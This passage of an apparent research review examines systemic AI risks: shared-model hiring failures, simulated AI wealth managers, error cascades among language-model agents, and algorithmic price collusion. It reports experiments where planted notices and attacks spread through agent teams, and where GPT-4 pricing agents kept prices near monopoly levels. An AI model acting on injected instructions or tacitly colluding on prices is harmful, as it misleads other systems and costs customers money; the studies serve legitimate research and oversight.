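- The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better people behind.

If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people on average if they both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower.

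The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In an example with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse with the shared algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm scored 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. The loss also disappears when the algorithm is much better than the humans. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in another a firm can do better with a competitor's algorithm than with an equally accurate human. Kleinberg and Raghavan could construct cases with very large losses, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in the hiring market it studies and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem is best read as a warning that firms won't necessarily correct a monoculture out of self-interest.

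### Measuring shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of what it calls outcome homogenisation. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. The ten employers score 1 if their errors are independent and about two million (0.2 divided by 0.2¹⁰) if they share a model. Scores can become enormous when there are many accurate systems, so it makes sense to report the raw share of people affected as well.

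The measure tracks shared failure separately from accuracy. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained several models on the same data, then trained others on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, but the models trained on the same data usually failed the same people more often.

Sharing a model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers built on a common model had more varied failures than classifiers trained from scratch. For language models, the effect depended on how developers adapted the common model to each task. The number of organisations using a model is therefore only a rough guide to how often they will fail together.

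*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an early study of commercial systems, examined services that recognised speech, facial emotion or the sentiment of a text, with three competing services for each task. On all eleven datasets, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

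When one service improved, it did little to correct the recordings, images and texts that both of its competitors also got wrong. These made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix.

Some of the excess shared failure may come from items that are simply hard. Toups and colleagues deliberately chose a comparison with independence, which counts these failures too, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person.

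### How similar language models are

Buying from different suppliers may not protect organisations from monoculture, because different companies' models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

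Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. Agreement can still cause harm when tempting answers explain it. If the same misleading CV leads two employers' models to underrate an applicant, both employers will reject that person.

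Studies of numerical estimates report similar correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts would remove only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

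*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities and found that their errors were correlated at 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the method. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Errors in the answer key explained little of the correlation. These studies used older or smaller models than the best available in December 2026, but Kim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shared error, which gives little reason to expect newer models to be more varied.

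### What has happened in hiring

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played a set of online games.

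Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, fewer than one person in a thousand would have got ten negative recommendations. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all use one vendor. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce.

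Few of the pymetrics applicants were assessed by exactly the same model twice, but most were assessed by different models from the same vendor, which reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Some of the repeated rejections may therefore reflect real differences between people, if the games measure something relevant to the job, which the study did not test. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied for a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

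Employers are now replacing specialised tools of this kind with general-purpose language models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different providers, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy, with one candidate's details varied to suggest different races, genders and ages. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. Deciding each model's preference by coin toss would exclude about 1% of candidates. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

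Most of the increase probably came from better assessments, since post-trained models gave more weight to skills and job history and so agreed more about who was qualified. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. Bone and colleagues used short synthetic profiles rather than full CVs, so these percentages may not apply to real hiring. The pattern still matters because candidates can't avoid a bias by applying to another employer if nearly all models share it.

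### What sharing a good model is worth

Sharing a model lets many users split the cost of building a good one, and one repair reaches them all. There is also a serious argument that total rejection is less common than the simple example suggests. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that employers with a vacancy usually fill it. If they all use the same ranking, the top candidate can take only one job, so the other employers move down the list. The number of people who find work may be the same as if the employers used different rankings, although who gets hired would differ.

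Kim and colleagues simulated markets in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When every firm used the same model, applicants who got a job tended to get one they liked better, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Sending more applications also helped less. Sending 30 instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job when all firms used one model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked people at random. This smaller advantage for frequent applicants may help people with little time to apply.

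Firms did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more correlated. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on the same randomly chosen model. Accuracy can therefore be worth some loss of diversity, though this doesn't justify putting everyone on a single model of average quality.

The harm from many organisations relying on the same model depends largely on whether they are allocating a fixed number of places, such as jobs. If they are, sharing a model mainly changes who misses out, which is most troubling when the same group keeps losing. If the number isn't fixed, a shared error can harm some people without benefiting anyone else. For example, when every diagnostic model misses a patient's cancer, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

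### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

Financial supervisors already worry about monoculture, the widespread use of similar models. Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) warned that it could leave institutions exposed to the same losses and amplify market reactions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested this with language-model agents in a simulated market. More capable agents behaved more alike, and when they relied on the same misleading information, the market became less stable than one with traders acting on random noise.

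In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage money for private clients in a market of cash and shares in 20 large American companies. The shares' underlying returns were resampled from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market. About 80% of them use one provider's model and the rest use four others, which matches worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026.

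The agents follow formulas and are not language models themselves. Kohli gave different providers' views a correlation of 0.48, based on measurements of real models, and made 40% of the variation in each agent's views personal to its client. Two things can make an agent trade:

- *Views.* The agent forms an opinion about which shares will do well, and updates the client's portfolio when the client starts a conversation. Clients do this more often after large market moves.
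- *Risk checks.* These run every day for every client. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once the client has lost 15% from the peak.

Selling pushes prices down, and the effect fades gradually as buyers return.

The average correlation between two agents' views is about 0.49. With a very large number of agents, the variance formula reduces to this correlation, so their views are equivalent to about two independent opinions (1 divided by 0.49). Splitting the agents equally among an unlimited number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the views of different providers' models are correlated too.

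The market-wide sell-offs in Kohli's study came from risk checks, which made many agents cut their holdings at the same time. The agents' uniformity did not cause them, because an agent that prefers one share to another sells one and buys the other, which has little effect on the market as a whole. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. For a given percentage of the market, concentrating the agents on fewer providers did not make the fall larger. The agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

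An error in one provider's model did much more harm when provision was concentrated. A burst of false pessimism in the dominant provider's model pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same error occurred at one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many providers there were.

Kohli also argues that model diversity reduces crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares at once, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among agents that traded strongly on their views, making those views more personal reduced crowding by 15%, while spreading the agents over ten providers reduced it by only 5%. Using ten providers made no clear difference among agents that traded less strongly.

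The remedies gave equally clear results for sell-offs. In the table, client welfare means yearly return adjusted for risk, and ± marks a 95% margin of error.

| Remedy | Change in the worst market falls | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| More personal views (80% of variation instead of 40%) | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
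| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Giving clients' risk checks different settings | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Capping agents' trading on days of heavy flow | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spreading, different settings and cap combined | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Using different settings was the best single remedy when checks that react to volatility caused the selling, and slower trading was best when checks that react to losses caused it. The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Its effect on client welfare was not distinguishable from zero in any of them.

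Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points when the combined remedy was applied. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final low was slightly shallower.

A supervisor would need to know how closely agents' trades move together, but no platform wants to hand over its clients' records. In Kohli's solution, each platform rescales every client's daily net trade to have an average of zero and a variance of one, then adds up the results. The platforms combine their totals using a cryptographic method that reveals only the overall sum, plus random noise to hide any individual. If *N* clients trade independently, the square of this sum averages *N*. If every pair of clients' trades has correlation *r*, it averages *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*. For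 1,000 clients, the average is 1,000 with no correlation and 300,700 with a correlation of 0.3. Dividing *N*² by this average gives the effective number of independent traders, which is about 3.3 when the correlation is 0.3.

Protecting privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when there are many clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error in the totals was 0.2%. Using these totals to trigger the cap on trading is harder, because with the same number of clients and the same setting, noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. This problem disappeared with a million clients.

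These results come from a simulation, since large-scale data on real agents' trading do not yet exist. The simulated market has no bonds or small companies, and other investors appear only through the formula for prices, so they can't step in to buy or try to sell before the agents do. The finding about concentration also depends on agents mostly choosing between shares. If a popular model's advice to all its users were to leave the stock market, the result would look more like the false-pessimism test. This dependence may explain the contrast with *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, whose simulated market has a single asset, according to Kohli. Traders in that market have nothing else to switch into, so those who share a view all push the same price.

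### What frameworks ask about market share and overlap

The main AI frameworks require very little information about how many organisations rely on the same model. The AI Act relies mostly on training computation to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission can also consider a model's number of users, but the provider has no duty to find out how many competing banks or employers rely on it. Recruitment tools count as high-risk, but the Act treats them the same way however many customers they have.

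The EU's Digital Services Act does base some duties on reach. As Hacker and colleagues explain, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the threshold counts the users of one service, so it doesn't measure the reach of a model that a thousand employers use behind the scenes.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to addressing the hiring problem because it requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Official guidance lets a vendor give the auditor pooled data from several employers. Such data could reveal whether the same people keep failing, but the audit compares selection rates between groups and does not follow individuals across employers. Pooling can also hide discrimination. At pymetrics, the combined selection rates for Black and white applicants were close enough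 to avoid scrutiny under American guidelines, but 10.6% of individual positions showed a significant disadvantage for Black applicants.

These rules place no general duty on deployers to find out how much their decisions overlap with others'. A wealth manager that tried would struggle to measure the overlap that mattered most in Kohli's simulation. Even if it knew its provider's exact market share, it would not know how many other firms' risk checks would trigger sales on the same day.

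## When a failure spreads from system to system

A shared model can make many organisations fail together, but a failure can also start in one system and spread to others built on different models, even if the systems have no direct relationship.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent misreads a news report and concludes that a valve maker is insolvent. It records this in an industry database that other buyers' agents also consult. A research agent reads the database and writes a market briefing. Agents that trust the briefing may treat it as independent confirmation of the database, although both rest on the same misreading. So many buyers then cancel their orders that the valve maker's credit score falls, and banks' agents that have seen neither the database nor the briefing refuse to renew its loans. A price, score or reputation that many agents read can thus spread an error to agents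 that never saw the original claim. In this case, the loss of orders and loans could bankrupt the valve maker and make the false claim true.

Harmful instructions can spread in a similar way because a language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other.

### The arithmetic of spread

A branching model, which epidemiologists use for infections, gives a rough idea of how far a fault will travel. If each affected system passes the fault to *R* others on average, the first system affects *R* more, those affect *R*² more, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first system, is:

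1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

*R* is the number of contacts each system has, multiplied by the chance of passing the fault to each one. With three contacts and a chance of 0.3, *R* is 0.9 and the expected total is ten failed systems. With six contacts and the same chance, *R* is 1.8, even though no single system has become less reliable. Each round of failures is nearly twice as large as the last on average, and the total has no limit in the model.

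A fault does not always spread widely when *R* is above 1. If each faulty system has six contacts and a 0.3 chance of passing the fault to each one, the fault still dies out about 19% of the time, because the first few systems may happen not to pass it on. When *R* is just below 1, small improvements help a lot. With three contacts, lowering the chance from 0.3 to 0.25 cuts the expected number of affected systems from ten to four.

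As with the bond funds' selling rule, the right limit for one system depends on how many others it reaches. To keep *R* below 1, a system with three contacts must pass on fewer than one in three of its faults to each contact, and a system with six must pass on fewer than one in six.

The model assumes that every contact is still unaffected, but in a closed group *R* falls as fewer unaffected systems remain. *R* is also an average, which hides large differences between systems. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of malicious content spreading among agents, 43% of the agents infected by the middle of the runs infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the spread.

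The simple model also leaves out correction. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it by multiplying the chance of passing an error on by a measure of how connected the agents are, then dividing by the rate at which agents drop the error. When every agent has the same number of contacts, this measure is that number. If the result is above 1, a small error will tend to grow.

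### Experiments with groups of agents

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested how extra contacts affected six copies of the language model Grok 4.3. They gave one copy a false answer to an invented question, which it could report to its contacts. Every copy also had a private source pointing to the right answer. The private sources had a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report had one of 80%. The first two results in the table come from 36 questions, and the last comes from 12 of these, for which the researchers let the error run its full course.

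| Contacts per agent | Average number of contacts that adopted the false answer from the first agent | Share of exposed contacts that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that eventually adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% | 33% |

The chance of adoption stayed at one in three, so the extra first-round spread came entirely from the extra contacts. But the agents followed the stated reliabilities perfectly, adopting the false answer only when their own source had a lower rating. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how easily a false claim misleads models in ordinary use. The error stopped at a third of the agents, even when the first agent passed it to more than one other on average, because only two of the six private sources had ratings below 80%. Agents with the other four never passed the error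 on.

Contact between agents also has benefits, because they can compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, each must hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In their illustration, *R* in such a group is 0.64 if agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, but 1.28 if they adopt two thirds. In the second case, any group with enough contact to reach that level of accuracy also has enough for errors to multiply.

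However, if an agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding contacts weakens each link and leaves *R* unchanged. This limit offers little protection when agents share a database, because a single entry reaches every reader without extra communication.

Xie and colleagues used a more realistic setting, with teams of agents built on six popular software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did so, even in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls agents' tendency to reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them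 independently "conformity bias".

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks where a manager agent directs several workers, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Later correction also meant undoing more contaminated work, from about one round at the second step to nearly four at the sixth. Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses. Xie and colleagues' more elaborate attacks corrupted the final result in over three-quarters of runs on five of the six frameworks.

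Discussion between agents does not reliably correct unintentional errors either. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage. They compared each debate with a vote among three copies that had read the same material but did not talk. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse. With two or three misinformed agents, debate recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy, though one of the three models tested often gained nothing.

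The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed with the group, but it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. Its answer was adopted in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy in debates that ended with a vote. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy.

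Chains of agents can also reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains in which two or three language models took turns revising an answer about a well-known subject, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

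The type of claim probably explains much of the contrast with the planted notice. A model can use its training to correct another model's mistake about photosynthesis, but not to check whether a company moved its data last month. Many facts that organisations' agents would exchange, such as whether an order has shipped or a supplier is solvent, are more like the claim in the notice.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these measurements with the structure of the whole workflow to predict how far errors would spread. Across three base models and six workflows, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. Testing agents individually can therefore reveal a good deal about the whole system, provided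 that somebody knows how the agents connect. A company can map these connections for its own agents, but nobody has such a map for a whole industry.

All these experiments used small groups of agents under one researcher's control, and in most, the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The experiments show that errors can spread between agents and what makes this easier, but not how often errors spread between different companies' systems. Older kinds of software offer evidence about systems with different owners.

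### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, American regulators found that the algorithm sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule works well if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought many of the contracts and resold them, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000 because traders are passing the same contracts around, a program that sells 9% of the volume doubles its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 1,800. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation of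 trading data, classifies only 16 of that day's 15,422 E-mini traders as high-frequency.

The trouble spread from futures to shares through prices. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buy orders for a large fund that tracks the same index fell to about a quarter of their morning level. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% within minutes before recovering. Their owners could suffer losses without having any connection to the fund manager.

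At 2:45:28 pm the futures exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices then stabilised and began to rise. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, following the same rule in the recovering market as it had in the collapsing one. This suggests that the danger it posed depended heavily on what other traders were doing.

Waddell & Reed, the firm identified as the seller, disputed the regulators' account, saying in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. That may be true, and it fits an ecosystem-level explanation, since a trade that is harmless on most days can be dangerous in a fragile market. However, a rule requiring every selling algorithm to take account of price would have made sense even for this algorithm considered alone. The crash probably resulted from both a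 weak standard for individual algorithms and a harmful interaction between systems.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, which crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Falcon contains AI models, but the fault was in a separate set of detection rules.

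CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to new rules that expected 21 inputs, while the software on each computer supplied 20. Several layers of testing missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value there, and computers that received it crashed when they tried to read data that did not exist.

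TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the failure affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Even so, television stations went off air, airlines faced major disruption and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

In the terms of the branching model, the CrowdStrike software fault had one source with millions of contacts, and the computers that crashed did not crash others. Further harm spread through organisations that depended on those computers, reaching people who may never have heard of CrowdStrike, such as patients who lost hospital appointments.

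A good standard for one provider could have prevented most of the original fault, so it was not an ecosystem-level harm. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of inputs and begun releasing such updates in stages. The case is better evidence of how much the damage from a fault depends on the component's position, since the same bug in a program with a hundred users would have been a minor nuisance. The manager agents in the experiment by Xie and colleagues are a similar example.

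### Where AI agents differ

Language-model agents are connected in similar ways. They react to prices that other agents move, and an update to a popular model or tool can change the behaviour of thousands of them at once. Both older cases developed faster than the affected organisations could consult each other, and a failure among agents would give organisations no more time.

The analogy is weaker for detecting a problem. A crashed computer is obvious, whereas an agent that has picked up a false claim keeps working, and its output may look normal. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 78 minutes, but a false claim about a supplier might circulate for weeks. Agents also reword what they pass on, which makes the error harder to trace.

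Language models are safer than the 2010 selling algorithm in one respect. They can flag an implausible input, as the falling error scores in the chains run by Jamshidi and colleagues suggest, while the algorithm could not check why volume was so high. But the stock market had an exchange that could halt trading for everyone at once, and agents that interact on the open internet have no common exchange. Regulators later extended such trading pauses to single shares, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported.

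### Why a careful organisation is still exposed

Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interaction with other systems. In the branching model, this duty lowers the chance that a system passes a fault on. With six contacts, halving that chance from 0.3 to 0.15 brings *R* down from 1.8 to 0.9, so a duty on each provider could be enough to contain a cascade. But providers don't control the number of contacts, and if customers connect each system to just one more, *R* rises to 1.05. The duty also won't cover the many agents outside the high-risk category.

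A deployer has more control over contacts. It can vet the tools and agents its own agent uses and refuse the ones it doesn't trust, but checking what those tools and agents rely on in turn is much harder. A buyer might vet the publisher of the briefing about the valve maker, find a reputable firm with a good record, and still receive the false claim.

CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem. They could choose to run Falcon one or two versions behind the latest release, so that others would discover any faults first. But this setting covered only new versions of the software. The faulty detection rules came through a separate channel, and customers could not delay those updates until CrowdStrike gave them control over the channel after the outage.

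Stronger protection is possible where one organisation runs all the agents. Xie and colleagues built a filter that breaks each message into separate claims, checks them against claims already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. But the filter has to sit between all the agents, and a company can't insert one into conversations between other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues find more generally that the less governance agents share, the fewer controls a deployer can use.

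Even a well-protected organisation can be at high risk if a failure has already spread widely around it. Suppose a careful firm's agent accepts a false claim from any one contact 15% of the time. If all six of its contacts pass on the claim, and each exposure is independent, the chance that the agent accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. A careless firm whose agent accepts such claims 30% of the time, but which has only one affected contact, runs a 30% risk. The careful firm is about twice as likely to accept the claim, because of failures in other organisations that it could not prevent.

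## When well-behaved agents produce a bad result together

Monocultures and cascades spread errors, so more accurate agents would reduce the harm they cause. But agents can also cause harm together when each does what its principal asked and none makes a mistake. Two sellers' pricing agents may keep prices high, which benefits the sellers and costs their customers money. In other cases the principals lose too, because each agent has to copy conduct that benefits its principal only while other agents refrain from it.

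### How two sellers can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. Each earns 6 a day when they compete and 10 a day when both charge a high price. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns 15 that day, but from the next day on the other shop competes too, and both earn 6 a day.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the shop's patience, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. A shop with a patience of 0.9 treats 10 tomorrow like 9 today. Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 15 today and 6 on every later day, so the high price is at least as good when:

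10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 5/9. In general, both sellers need a patience of at least:

(deviation profit − collusive profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here the deviation profit is what a seller earns on the day it undercuts. A threshold of 5/9 is low, since most businesses value tomorrow's profit at well over half of today's.

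Slow reactions make high prices harder to sustain. If the other shop needs a week to notice the lower price, the cheater earns 15 for seven days, and the condition becomes δ⁷ ≥ 5/9, or a daily patience of about 0.92. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes this delay. Adding sellers also makes high prices harder to sustain. If *n* sellers offer identical goods and competition drives profit to zero, a cheater can take the whole market, and the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

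The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will arrive at them, because competing every day is also stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this kind of theory does not predict which outcome a given pair of learning programs will reach, so researchers have to run the programs to find out.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

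In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of long-run profit. After each period, the program moved one cell towards the profit it had just earned plus the discounted value of its best next move. It chose prices at random at first and relied more on the table over time. Neither program was instructed to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

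Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level, mostly within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program ended up worse off in the long run than if it had not cut its price. The results also largely matched the patience formula, which gives a threshold of about 0.4 in this market. With a patience of 0.95 the gain was around 85%, but at 0.35 it fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that the coarse price steps could produce by themselves.

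The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion (high prices without any agreement) among three sellers and almost never among four, though some newer experiments have found more.

The main weakness of the study is how slowly the programs settled down. At typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods, or more than 2,300 years if they change prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they present the result as a proof of concept. Other learning methods often fail to collude. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices after ten million periods.

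### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. It covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, explain its methods in a shorter article with the same title.

Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

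Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the study predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that head offices help pay for new technology.

Adopting the software raised a station's margin (the gap between its price and its costs) by roughly 15%. The gain appeared only where stations had local competitors. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, stations without rivals should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, that is about 3 cents more.

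Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to match a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to match the cut at once.

These figures depend on the method. An earlier working-paper version under Assad's name put the average rise at 9%, and the rise in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software at 28%. Both versions found a rise, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also could not see which product each station had bought, so they cannot tell whether the effect came from rivals sharing one program or from separate programs adapting to each other. German stations must publish their prices, which makes it unusually easy for software to track competitors. The study still matters here because, in two-station markets, one station's software made no measurable difference to margins until its rival had software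 too.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each agent received its costs, its recent sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or how to treat a rival.

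The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business could easily choose either wording without expecting the choice to matter.

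Many of the agents' notes that mentioned price wars recommended avoiding them, which may help explain the agents' pricing. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 5% of the monopoly markup more. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

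In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, between a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain on Calvano's scale was about 43%, lower than the Q-learning programs' gain, but it took only 300 periods.

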